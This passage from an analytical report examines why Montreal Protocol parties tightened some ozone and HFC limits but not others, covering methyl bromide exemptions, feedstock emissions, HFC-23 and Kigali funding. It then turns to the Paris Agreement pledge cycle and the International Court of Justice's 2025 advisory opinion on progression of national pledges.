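The 2030 phase-out is also not quite complete. From 2030 to 2040, a developing country may still consume an average of 2.5 per cent of its baseline each year to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that existed in 2030. Because the limit is a ten-year average, the country could use the entire allowance, equal to 25 per cent of its baseline, in a single year.

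Developed countries gave up less. With a cap of 100 units, their total allowance for 2010 to 2029 fell from 230 to 180, entirely because the limit for 2010 to 2014 dropped from 35 to 25 per cent of the cap. The new text also extended the steps, which had covered only consumption, to production.

UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, which accompanied the adjustment, tied the faster schedule to funding. The parties agreed that the Multilateral Fund's coming budgets would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs". They also told the fund's executive committee to change its eligibility rules for factories built after 1995 and for firms converting a second time. A company that had already replaced CFCs with HCFCs might now have to replace the HCFCs, so the rules on second conversions mattered to the countries that had moved first.

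The adjustments became binding on 14 May 2008, about eight months after the meeting.

### Can an adjustment loosen a limit?

UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, from 2018, added fire protection, rocket-engine manufacture and burn treatment to the permitted uses of both the developed countries' 0.5 per cent allowance and the developing countries' 2.5 per cent allowance.

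These additions did not change the maximum quantities. For the country with a cap of 580 tonnes, the 0.5 per cent allowance is 2.9 tonnes a year both before and after. Actual consumption could still rise, because a country with little cooling equipment to service might previously have left part of its allowance unused.

Another clause in the same text exempts from the zero limit any production or consumption that the parties decide is necessary for uses they agree are essential, with no numerical ceiling. CFCs and halons had been subject to a similar clause since 1992, and this one brought HCFCs into line with them. Each exemption still needs a decision by the parties, so the adjustment made more consumption possible without granting any amount.

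The parties gave their reasons in UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*. The technology panel had reported in 2018 that developed countries would still need HCFCs after 2020 for laboratory work, fire-protection equipment and a few niche applications. The parties had also agreed in 2007 to consider essential uses for developed countries by 2015, but did not act until 2018, a little over a year before the ban. They asked the panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on stocks, recycling and alternatives, to help them decide whether the extra uses are still necessary.

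In 2007 the parties adopted "adjustments and reductions" of production and consumption, but the depositary's notice of the 2018 decision, United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), refers only to "adjustments". Apart from this wording, the legal route was the same, and the 2018 changes took effect on 21 June 2019. Governments can use this procedure to relax a limit quickly as well as to tighten it, and in this case they relaxed it for small quantities on technical advice.

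### Effects on stratospheric chlorine

NOAA compares versions of the treaty by projecting equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine under each one. This is its combined measure of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine. The projections are for the middle latitudes and assume that every country complies fully.

| Version | Projected chlorine measure |
|---|---|
| No treaty, with 3% annual growth | Nearly ten times the 1980 level by the mid-2050s |
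| 1987 terms | Long-term rise, slower than without a treaty |
| London, 1990 | Still a long-term rise |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Long-term decline |
| All changes up to 2007 | Back to the 1980 level around mid-century |
| No emissions at all from 2011 | Back to the 1980 level about 13 years sooner |

The chlorine measure keeps rising under the London terms but declines under the Copenhagen terms, and the Copenhagen amendment probably accounts for more of that change than the adjustments do. Under the London terms, CFC consumption would have ended in developed countries by 2000 and in developing ones by 2010. If the chlorine measure kept rising long after that, most of the increase must have come from chemicals London had not banned, such as HCFCs and methyl bromide. The parties used the Copenhagen amendment to control both. The Copenhagen adjustments set earlier dates for the CFC bans, which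 lowers the peak and speeds up the decline, but they could not have stopped growth in chemicals the Protocol did not yet cover.

London is the stronger case for adjustments, at least for CFCs, because the changes agreed there replaced a permanent 50 per cent allowance with a complete phase-out for every party to the Protocol.

In NOAA's modelling, worldwide ozone depletion without the treaty would also have at least doubled between 1990 and 2010 and gone far beyond that by mid-century, causing more skin cancer and cataracts. These figures depend on the same growth assumption, but emissions peaked in 1988, a year before the first freeze took effect. Firms may have been anticipating the new limits, in which case the treaty still caused the decline, or they may have been responding to national rules and consumer pressure, and the date of the peak doesn't show which.

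The last row of the table shows that further tightening could have done little to speed up recovery. Even ending all emissions in 2011 would have brought it forward by only about 13 years, and that would have meant stopping leaks from old refrigerators and foam, which adjustments could not have done.

The climate benefit is harder to measure because it depends on what replaces each gas. NOAA credits the 2007 adjustment with reducing HCFCs' contribution to future warming as well as to ozone loss. But switching from an HCFC to a strongly warming HFC cancels part of the climate gain. In 2007 the parties tried to limit this by telling the fund to prioritize cost-effective projects whose substitutes do less harm to the climate. They didn't require such substitutes, though, and in 2010 NOAA still expected HFC emissions to grow substantially.

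### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Atmospheric measurements agree with the direction of the projections. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

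A newer assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has an executive summary on its web page. The page lists the full report for release at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the treaty's effect. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) measured that year's greatest shortfall of ozone at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole grew to 10.5 million square miles (about 27 million square kilometres), its largest in a decade, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Scientists attributed the growth to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the Antarctic. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square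 miles larger, or about 10 to 20 per cent, with ozone-depleting substances at their 2000 peak. Without the treaty, chlorine would have risen far above that peak, so this estimate does not capture the treaty's full effect.

Despite the adjustments, emissions have grown from ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals). The Protocol doesn't restrict this use. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the feedstock produced would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the study estimates that about 3.6 per cent escapes and finds that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If emissions continue at current rates, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the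 middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven), to about 2073.

Even without the seven-year delay, that date would be 2066, which does not fit WMO's 2040 for most of the world. The two estimates probably measure recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the end date. The exclusion is part of the Protocol's definition of production. An adjustment can lower the limit on production, but changing that definition would probably require an amendment.

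## Why were some chemicals tightened repeatedly and others not?

The parties can use the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure for any chemical that has a limit, so the procedure alone doesn't explain why they tightened the CFC limits after three years but haven't changed the HFC limits in ten. Comparing chemicals within the treaty keeps the voting rules and most of the governments roughly the same, which makes it easier to see what else mattered.

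| Chemical or use | Does the Protocol limit the quantity? | Have the parties tightened it? |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in three rounds |
| HCFCs | Yes | Yes, in two rounds, before loosening it slightly |
| Methyl bromide for farms and buildings | Yes, with exemptions for critical uses | Yes, in three rounds |
| Methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment | No | No |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock | No | No |
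| HFCs | Yes, under the Kigali Amendment | No |
| HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22 | Governments have duties to control emissions | No |

In practice, the parties seem to have adopted every adjustment by consensus. In July 2026 they held an extraordinary meeting to settle a dispute over committee membership, and the head of the Ozone Secretariat hoped they could avoid a vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reports in *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) that a vote would have been the first under the Protocol. The two-thirds rule may still have influenced earlier bargaining, but any explanation of why a limit became stricter also has to explain why no government held out against it.

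### Two exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is the closest comparison because the parties treated two sets of its uses differently. The ban applies to farmers and building fumigators unless the parties grant their government a critical-use exemption.

Three governments applied in 2022. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Fourth* (2022), a briefing for that year's meeting, sets out what the specialist committee on methyl bromide recommended:

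- Australia asked for 14.49 tonnes for strawberry runners (young plants that growers sell to farms). The committee recommended none, because it expected another fumigant, methyl iodide, to be available in time. Australia could reapply if it was not.
- Canada asked for 5.017 tonnes for the same purpose. The committee recommended 3.857, because growers could produce some of the plants without soil.
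- South Africa asked for 20 tonnes to treat buildings for wood-destroying insects. The committee recommended 19.

The three requests total about 40 tonnes, compared with the 8,942 tonnes the parties approved for the United States alone for 2005. TEAP (2023), the technology panel, described the phase-out of methyl bromide as virtually complete outside quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Actual remaining use could be higher, because the committee estimated that about 1,200 tonnes might remain in old stocks that governments don't have to report.

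Quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which kill pests in traded goods, need no such application and have no cap or end date. In 2026 the panel's methyl bromide committee told governments that these uses continued unabated although effective and safer alternatives existed, and that the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere had stopped falling. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that over the past decade China and New Zealand sharply reduced their consumption, while India and Pakistan increased theirs.

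This contrast suggests that the form of an exemption matters. A critical-use exemption lapses unless the parties renew it, so a government that wants one has to show that alternatives won't work. Governments can continue quarantine uses without showing this. Part of the difference may be technical, since the committee reported fewer alternatives for quarantine uses than for pre-shipment uses. But pre-shipment uses are also outside the limits.

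### The dispute over feedstocks

The Protocol is similarly phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant but lets factories use it as a raw material, or feedstock. The panel's chemicals committee reported in 2026 that HCFCs such as HCFC-22 accounted for most of the growth in feedstock use since 2020. It traced the recent rise in feedstock emissions mainly to demand for tetrafluoroethylene and hexafluoropropylene, which manufacturers use to make fluorinated plastics.

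In November 2025, governments meeting in Nairobi failed to agree even to request more information about feedstocks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes four days of talks on a draft that would have invited governments to submit data voluntarily. Some delegates objected to the extra work, and others argued that emissions were a matter for the UN climate convention. One asked what the proposal was for, given that the Protocol's definition of production excludes feedstocks. Supporters replied that emissions appeared to be much higher than the parties had assumed.

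The negotiators first deleted the invitation to provide data on emissions from processes that make or use feedstocks. They then disagreed over whether the technology panel should model how these emissions might affect the ozone layer. By the last day, some governments thought the remaining text added nothing to work already under way, and the group abandoned it.

*An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that attended, identifies Saudi Arabia and India as the main opponents of the draft. According to EIA, the European Union and Switzerland tried to save one remaining paragraph, but the United States and Australia blocked it because an earlier decision already covered the point. EIA argues that Article 9 of the Protocol already requires governments to cooperate on research into reducing emissions. It also cites a scientific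 estimate that feedstock emissions were as high as 146 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2019.

The Ozone Secretariat mentions no feedstock decision in its summary of the next meeting, held in Kigali in November 2026.

### Has the HFC schedule changed since 2016?

The Kigali Amendment set a full schedule for HFCs at the outset. Micronesia and Mauritius had first proposed covering these gases in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the timetable as it stood ten years after adoption. Developed countries have faced limits since 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent cut in 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. Ten others, known as group 2 and including India, Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, have until 2028 to freeze their use and until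 2047 to cut it by 85 per cent.

The parties have not tightened this schedule. Their most recent adjustments, in 2018, concerned HCFCs, and the Secretariat's summary of the November 2026 meeting reports no change to the HFC limits.

They did create a review process. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, adopted alongside the amendment, asks the technology panel to review alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that, so the next review is due in 2027. The decision does not require the parties to reconsider the limits when they receive a review.

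The 2022 review found good technical prospects for faster cuts. Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni presented its findings again in *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024). Refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps account for about 80 per cent of HFC use, weighted by warming effect, and most applications in that sector had alternatives that warm the climate less. Several important applications had widely available alternatives with a global warming potential below 10, compared with 3,922 for R-404A, a blend long used in refrigerated lorries. The main reservation was that some developing countries had limited access to the alternatives.

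In the panel's separate 2024 review, Carvalho and colleagues compared the ten group 2 countries with other developing countries on criteria such as cost, safety and ease of maintenance. The parties had commissioned the review in 2016 to help them decide whether to give these countries two more years to comply. The only difference the panel found was that industries and consumers in the ten countries might not accept a refrigerant as technically proven even if other countries already used it. The panel did not assess whether the ten could achieve particular cuts by particular dates, and left any change in the schedule to the parties.

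The parties responded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10* by requesting a 2026 update on the barriers to alternatives in group 2 countries, the options for overcoming them and the cost of adoption. So far, the reviews have produced useful technical information but no new limit.

The schedule leaves plenty of room for tightening. Rwanda, for example, may consume up to 90 per cent of its baseline from 2029, 70 per cent from 2035, half from 2040 and a fifth from 2045, according to targets that allAfrica reports. A country with those steps and a baseline of 100 units could consume 1,140 units from 2029 to 2044:

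(6 × 90) + (5 × 70) + (5 × 50) = 1,140

If the parties brought the last three steps forward by five years, the total would be 790, or 31 per cent less:

90 + (5 × 70) + (5 × 50) + (5 × 20) = 790

*10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) calls for ways to strengthen the current HFC phase-down. Fourteen civil-society groups asked the November 2026 meeting for faster HFC cuts, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

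Ten years without an adjustment does not prove that the procedure has failed for HFCs. The main tightening of developing countries' HCFC schedule came only after twelve years, and group 2 countries have not yet reached their first HFC limit. From the start, the Kigali schedule also required much deeper final cuts than the 50 per cent governments promised for CFCs in 1987.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first targets. In developing countries, the decline began in 2023, a year before most of them had a limit. National plans and better substitutes may have caused it, but some of the decline could be a return to normal after a period of high purchases. Most of these countries' future allowances depend on their consumption in baseline years that ended in 2022, so buying more HFCs after that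 did not increase their allowances.

Some countries are having trouble with the existing HFC limits. EIA (2025) listed 14 countries whose HFC use concerned it. In their most recent year of data, 11 reported consumption at least 25 per cent above baseline, including two that were more than 100 per cent above. Governments in that position have a clear reason to resist an earlier deadline.

### Emissions missing from official figures

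The Protocol relies on governments' own figures, so illegal or unreported emissions can make a limit look more effective than it is. In 2018, scientists found unexpected emissions of CFC-11, eight years after the deadline for developing countries to stop consuming CFCs. The limit was already zero, so tightening it would not have helped. Old foam still releases some of the gas, but too little to explain the measurements. EIA exposed illegal production in China and argues that the case revealed major gaps in how the parties monitor and verify compliance.

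HFC-23 poses a similar but larger problem for the climate. Factories create it when they make HCFC-22 and can destroy it instead of releasing it. According to IISD, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of CO₂ over a century, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for 222 years.

Scientists can estimate these emissions by adding up what factories should release or by measuring the gas in the air. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the two estimates differed by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes in 2025. At the warming potential above, the gap is equivalent to about 142 to 197 million tonnes of CO₂.

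The gap opened around 2014, when reported HFC-23 emissions fell but estimates from atmospheric measurements did not. NRDC cites studies that attribute 20 to 50 per cent of the gap to eastern and northern China, which leaves at least half unexplained. Until 2015, a UN scheme let factories earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, and they may have had less reason to run their destruction equipment after the scheme ended. The technology panel noted the coincidence in timing but called any connection speculative.

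The parties have responded mainly by requesting data. In 2025, one delegation wanted more detail from the panels about the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the negotiators removed the reference. In 2026, the parties encouraged governments to voluntarily share emissions data from atmospheric observations and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat had said in 2022 that large parts of Asia, South America and Africa had almost no monitoring of this kind.

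Formal reporting is much more complete. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had submitted their data for 2024, though that doesn't establish that the figures are accurate.

The parties can act more firmly when they know which country has exceeded its limit. In 2025 they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea until it returns to compliance, which EIA describes as the first such suspension under the Protocol.

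### Which explanations fit?

Good substitutes, and companies willing to sell them, explain much of the early tightening. The difference between early and later cases also depends on who has to persuade whom before a rule can change.

New science helps explain why governments that had accepted a 50 per cent cut in CFCs soon agreed to a ban, since evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone became much stronger after 1987. It doesn't explain the later cases, because better measurements of feedstock and HFC-23 emissions led to no new limits. Nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas that comes largely from farming, is another difficult case. Lesotho called it the last such gas outside the Protocol and proposed a further scientific and technical assessment, but withdrew the proposal in July 2026.

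Substitutes and producers' interests explain more of the difference. Chemical companies that lost CFC sales could sell HCFCs and HFCs to the same customers, and by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The incentives are different for feedstocks, because a plastics manufacturer that needs HCFC-22 as an ingredient can't simply replace it with another coolant. HFC-23 is a waste gas to be destroyed, so there is no replacement product to sell.

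Strict limits also encourage companies to develop substitutes, so the substitutes available at the time of an adjustment are partly a result of earlier limits. Durwood Zaelke, who campaigns for fast climate action, said in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest.

The parties did not always wait for substitutes before banning production of a chemical. Developed countries had to end halon production in 1994, yet in 2026 aircraft still relied on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo compartments. Recycled stocks made the ban workable for decades. The technology panel expects them to run out around 2035, give or take four years, whereas aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least fifty years.

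Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, emphasises the role of the expert panels. In his account, engineers from the industries that used the chemicals could work out which cuts were feasible, and their companies took the results seriously. That fits the early CFC decisions, but expert advice was not enough in the later cases. The panels reported alternatives to methyl bromide in quarantine and to HFCs in most equipment, but the parties did not tighten the controls on either. The 2024 HFC review also did not assess how quickly countries could switch to alternatives, which is the judgement that matters most in Parson's account.

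Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, puts trade restrictions at the center of his explanation. The parties refused to trade controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out and harder for production to move abroad. The restrictions probably helped adjustments too, since a government could escape a stricter limit only by leaving the Protocol and facing them.

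But the parties applied trade restrictions to methyl bromide as well as CFCs, so the restrictions can't explain why one set of methyl bromide uses nearly disappeared and the other did not. Participation isn't the main obstacle for HFCs either, since 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that the US government supported the CFC limits because it expected the health gains for Americans to far exceed the cost of replacing the chemicals. The case of methyl bromide is consistent with this view. Its remaining uses mattered greatly to particular growers, and the United States sought large exemptions from the ban it had accepted.

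HFC-23 is a harder case for Sunstein's explanation. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that the agency calls destroying the gas one of the most cost-effective climate measures available. A country that pays for this receives only part of the global benefit, which could give it less reason to act. For developing countries, however, the 2016 decision made the cost eligible for international funding. A proper test of the explanation would need estimates of each country's costs and benefits when it took each decision.

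Exemptions probably made strict dates easier to accept. Governments could agree to end CFC and methyl bromide use without being certain that every user would find an alternative in time. The Kigali deal similarly lets 34 hot countries exempt certain types of air conditioner for renewable four-year periods if suitable alternatives don't exist. While equipment is exempt, the Multilateral Fund doesn't pay to replace the HFCs in it, so governments have some reason not to claim the exemption unnecessarily. These provisions may have helped governments agree in 2016, but they have not led to faster cuts since.

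Charles Sabel and David Victor, who study how governments regulate under uncertainty, see the Protocol as a system for learning in which regulators set demanding goals, companies discover what is possible, and the parties revise the rules. The decline in critical-use requests supports this account because the committee could reduce an exemption as soon as it found growers had another option.

The parties also learned from the HFC reviews, but this did not change the limits. A likely reason is that the existing HFC schedule continues unless the parties decide to change it, so governments that are content with it don't have to provide any evidence. Critical uses, by contrast, are banned unless the parties approve a request, so users have to provide evidence to keep their exemption. Feedstocks and quarantine uses are protected in the same way as the HFC schedule, because their exemptions continue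 if the parties do nothing.

The Multilateral Fund best explains why developing countries accepted stricter limits. The same amendment gave them the fund and the power to block adjustments, and in 2007 the parties promised enough money to cover the agreed extra costs of faster HCFC cuts. The fund can't explain the early deadlines for developed countries, which pay into it. It also hasn't closed the HFC-23 gap, although it can pay for equipment to destroy the gas.

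Funding is now a constraint on further HFC cuts. Before the November 2026 meeting, the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. The parties agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million was left over from earlier funding. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

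Donors dispute how much of this is a real shortfall. At the July 2026 talks, the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan asked the panel to base its estimates on countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum allowed. Australia and the United States argued that the previous package had far exceeded developing countries' needs. Several developing countries, including China and Indonesia, wanted the fund to match the panel's estimate. That estimate covered the cost of meeting existing limits, so a faster HFC schedule would probably require more money over the same period.

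## What does the Paris pledge cycle require of governments?

The Paris Agreement requires each government to submit a pledge every five years, report on its emissions and make a genuine effort to meet the target it chose. A government that tries and falls short hasn't necessarily broken the agreement. Paris sets no national limits like the one in the Montreal Protocol that North Korea exceeded, which allowed the protocol's parties to suspend HCFC trade with the country.

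Lawyers disagree about whether each new pledge has to be stronger than the last. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, concluded that it does.

### One turn of the cycle

Governments report on their emissions and policies, review their collective progress in the global stocktake, and then submit new pledges.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | First global stocktake |
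| End of 2024 | First biennial reports due |
| February 2025 | New pledges due, mostly with targets for 2035 |
| End of 2026 | Second biennial reports due |
| 2028 | Second global stocktake; third biennial reports due at the end of the year |
| 2030 | Next pledges due |

The parties can change the dates of the stocktakes, and they set the exact deadlines for pledges. In the decision adopting the agreement (United Nations, 2015), they asked governments that had not yet sent a first pledge to do so well before the November 2016 conference. Later pledges are due nine to twelve months before the relevant conference, so the deadline for the November 2025 meeting in Belém, Brazil, was in February. The same decision requires governments to report at least every two years, except for the least developed countries and small island states.

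Under Article 13, a government's report must contain an inventory of the country's emissions and enough information to track progress towards its pledge. Technical experts review the report and consider whether the country is carrying out its pledge and where it could improve. The government then discusses its progress with other parties. Article 13 does not require the experts to judge whether the target was demanding enough, and it requires the whole process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive".

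The first stocktake concluded in December 2023 that the parties were not yet collectively on track to meet the agreement's goals. It recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require global greenhouse gas emissions to fall 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, relative to 2019. The parties did not divide those cuts among countries, so a government could endorse both figures and still leave most of the cuts to other countries.

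They also encouraged all governments to submit targets that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, in line with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. In the same paragraph, they reaffirmed that each government determines its own pledge.

Governments then had about fourteen months to turn the stocktake into new pledges. The timing also means they set each target before they know whether they met the previous one. A country with a 2030 target has to submit its next pledge in 2030, before that year's emissions data exist. So it could promise more for 2040 and miss its 2030 target a few months later.

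### Which duties are binding?

The negotiators chose their verbs carefully, since in international agreements "shall" normally creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives permission. In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, Rajamani counts eleven paragraphs of Article 4 that contain "shall", three with "should" and three with "will". The table shows the clauses that matter most for the cycle, as worded in the treaty text published by the UNFCCC.

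| Clause | Key words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4(2), first sentence | "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges | Binding duty to have a pledge |
| 4(2), second sentence | "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" the pledge | Binding duty to try |
| 4(3) | each pledge "will represent a progression" and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | Disputed |
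| 4(9) | "shall communicate" a pledge every five years | Binding duty to submit on time |
| 4(11) | "may at any time adjust" a pledge to raise its ambition | Permission |
| 13(7) | "shall regularly provide" emissions data and information on progress | Binding duty to report |
| 14(3) | the stocktake "shall inform" new pledges "in a nationally determined manner" | Governments must take it into account but choose their response |
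| 15(2) | the compliance committee is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" | No penalties |

Article 4(2) contains two kinds of duty. Submitting a pledge is an obligation of result, so a government that submits nothing is in breach however hard it tried. Carrying out the pledge is an obligation of conduct, which a government can meet through sufficient effort even if it misses the target. The treaty describes a pledge as something a party "intends to achieve" and requires measures "with the aim of" achieving it, neither of which guarantees the outcome.

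Suppose a government pledges to emit no more than 60 million tonnes in 2030. It introduces and enforces a carbon tax, but a drought shuts down its hydroelectric dams and emissions reach 66 million. The government has probably complied with Article 4(2). A government that made the same pledge and adopted no policies would probably be in breach, even if a recession cut its emissions to 60 million.

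The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, set binding targets. It required developed countries and some former communist ones to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, and missing a target could be a breach of international law. New targets required an amendment. The parties adopted one in December 2012 for the years 2013–2020, but it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. They have not agreed on any further Kyoto targets since. Under the Paris Agreement, governments can renew their targets without waiting for ratification, but those targets have less legal force.

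Article 4(11) lets a government adjust its own pledge at any time to raise its ambition, whereas a Montreal adjustment binds every party. The clause neither authorizes nor expressly forbids lowering a target between rounds.

The compliance committee can act when a government fails to submit a pledge on time, and it has done so. According to Rajamani, it holds governments to account only for that procedural failure, not for what their pledges contain. The committee therefore has less reason to act against a government that submits a very weak pledge on time than against one that submits no pledge.

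### Why is progression hard to judge?

The Montreal Protocol fixes the baselines for its limits, but under the Paris Agreement governments choose the baseline, the target year, the gases and parts of the economy to include, and any conditions. They can change these choices from one pledge to the next, so a pledge with a larger percentage cut can permit more emissions than the one before it.

A hypothetical country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005 and 80 million in 2015. Its first pledge was to cut emissions to 60 million tonnes by 2030, 25 per cent below the 2015 level. The table compares this pledge with four possible pledges for 2035, each with a headline cut of at least 35 per cent.

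| Pledge for 2035 | Calculation | Emissions allowed (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% below 2005 | 100 × 0.65 | 65 |
| 35% below 2005, carbon dioxide only | (80 × 0.65) + 20 of other gases | 72 |
| 40% below a forecast of 125 for 2035 | 125 × 0.60 | 75 |
| 35% below 2005 with foreign funding, 20% without | 100 × 0.65 or 100 × 0.80 | 65 or 80 |

The second row assumes that carbon dioxide made up 80 of the 100 million tonnes in 2005 and that other gases stay at 20 million tonnes. All four pledges have a target date five years later than the original pledge but allow more than its 60 million tonnes. To improve on the first pledge, the country would have to promise a cut of more than 40 per cent from its 2005 level.

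A pledge with a smaller percentage can also be an improvement if it covers more emissions. If this country had first promised a 40 per cent cut from 2005 in its energy sector alone, and that sector produced 60 of the 100 million tonnes, it could have emitted 36 million tonnes from energy and perhaps 40 million from everything else. A later pledge to cut all emissions by 30 per cent from 2005 would lower the total from 76 million to 70 million tonnes. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, expects scrutiny of progression to cover a pledge's scope as well as its headline number.

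A target for a single year also doesn't limit emissions in the years before it. Two countries could each emit 80 million tonnes in 2025 and promise to emit 60 million in 2035. If one cuts 2 million tonnes a year, it emits 690 million from 2026 to 2035. If the other makes the whole cut in the final year, it emits 780 million. Both meet their targets, but the second emits 90 million tonnes more. The Montreal Protocol avoids most of this problem by limiting consumption in every year of the schedule.

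Conditional pledges are difficult to assess because Article 9 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to fund developing countries but doesn't specify how much. Its clause on increasing climate finance over time uses the weaker "should". A poorer government can make its stronger target depend on this funding, and if the money doesn't arrive, only the weaker target applies. Montreal Protocol funding, by contrast, helps countries meet limits that are already known.

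Governments have discussed standardising some of these choices, which they call the "features" of pledges, for more than a decade. In 2015 they agreed to continue the discussion, in 2018 they postponed it to 2024, and in 2024 they postponed it to 2026. Some governments oppose any guidance because it would limit their freedom to write their own pledges. Those that want guidance disagree about whether it should cover only emissions or also adaptation and financial support.

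A 2018 decision requires each government to explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious and how the pledge improves on its last one. This makes a change of baseline easier for outsiders to spot, but no official body rules on whether the explanation is convincing.

### What did the International Court of Justice decide?

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ and the UN Climate Regime* (2025) notes that the case drew the highest participation in the court's history. In its answer of 23 July 2025, published as the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the court unanimously rejected several governments' argument that the content of a pledge was entirely up to them.

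The court accepted that Article 4(3) says "will" where other clauses say "shall", but still read the word as a requirement. Each pledge "must become more demanding over time". The judges did not define progression precisely, so the opinion doesn't settle which baseline or gases a government should use to compare its pledges.

They interpreted "highest possible ambition" to mean that a pledge must be able to contribute adequately to the temperature goal. They based this partly on Article 3, which links governments' efforts to the purpose of the agreement. They also argued that the duties to explain and account for pledges would be meaningless if governments could promise whatever they liked.

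The legal standard is due diligence, which here means a government must do its utmost. What counts as enough depends on a country's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Bansard, who leads the Earth Negotiations Bulletin team, suggests this emphasis could give new momentum to efforts to define fair shares in practice.

Finally, the court required the pledges, taken together, to be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. This test is demanding but hard to apply to any one country. If the pledges together would allow too much warming, a court couldn't tell which governments had promised too little without first deciding each country's fair share, and the parties have never agreed on how to do that.

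The judges stayed closer to the treaty's wording on carrying out pledges. Governments must make their best efforts to meet their targets, but they do not have to guarantee that they will. They must take measures "reasonably capable of achieving" the targets, such as laws and a working system of enforcement. This duty includes regulating private companies.

### How much force does the opinion have?

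An advisory opinion is not itself binding, but Foster points out that such opinions often clarify law that is binding. She welcomes the court's reading of Article 4(3) and thinks the court's most important contribution on pledges is its finding that governments cannot simply choose what their pledges contain. Le Moli also approves, saying in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement* that this interpretation better reflects the spirit of the agreement.

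Rajamani agrees with the aim but finds parts of the reasoning weak. Elsewhere in Article 4, the negotiators used "will" for predictions, such as that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries, and "shall" for duties. She therefore argues that Article 4(3), which uses "will", expresses a strong expectation that pledges will improve but does not oblige governments to improve them.

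Rajamani also questions how the court found requirements for the content of pledges in Article 4(2). The judges relied on their reading of the 1992 climate convention, which obliges developed countries to adopt policies. They held that a government cannot meet that obligation with a mere formality. Rajamani replies that the sentence in Article 4(2) is about submitting a document, so it is harder to read a standard of quality into it. She finds the court's case for content standards more convincing when it relies on the agreement as a whole, climate science and other rules of international law.

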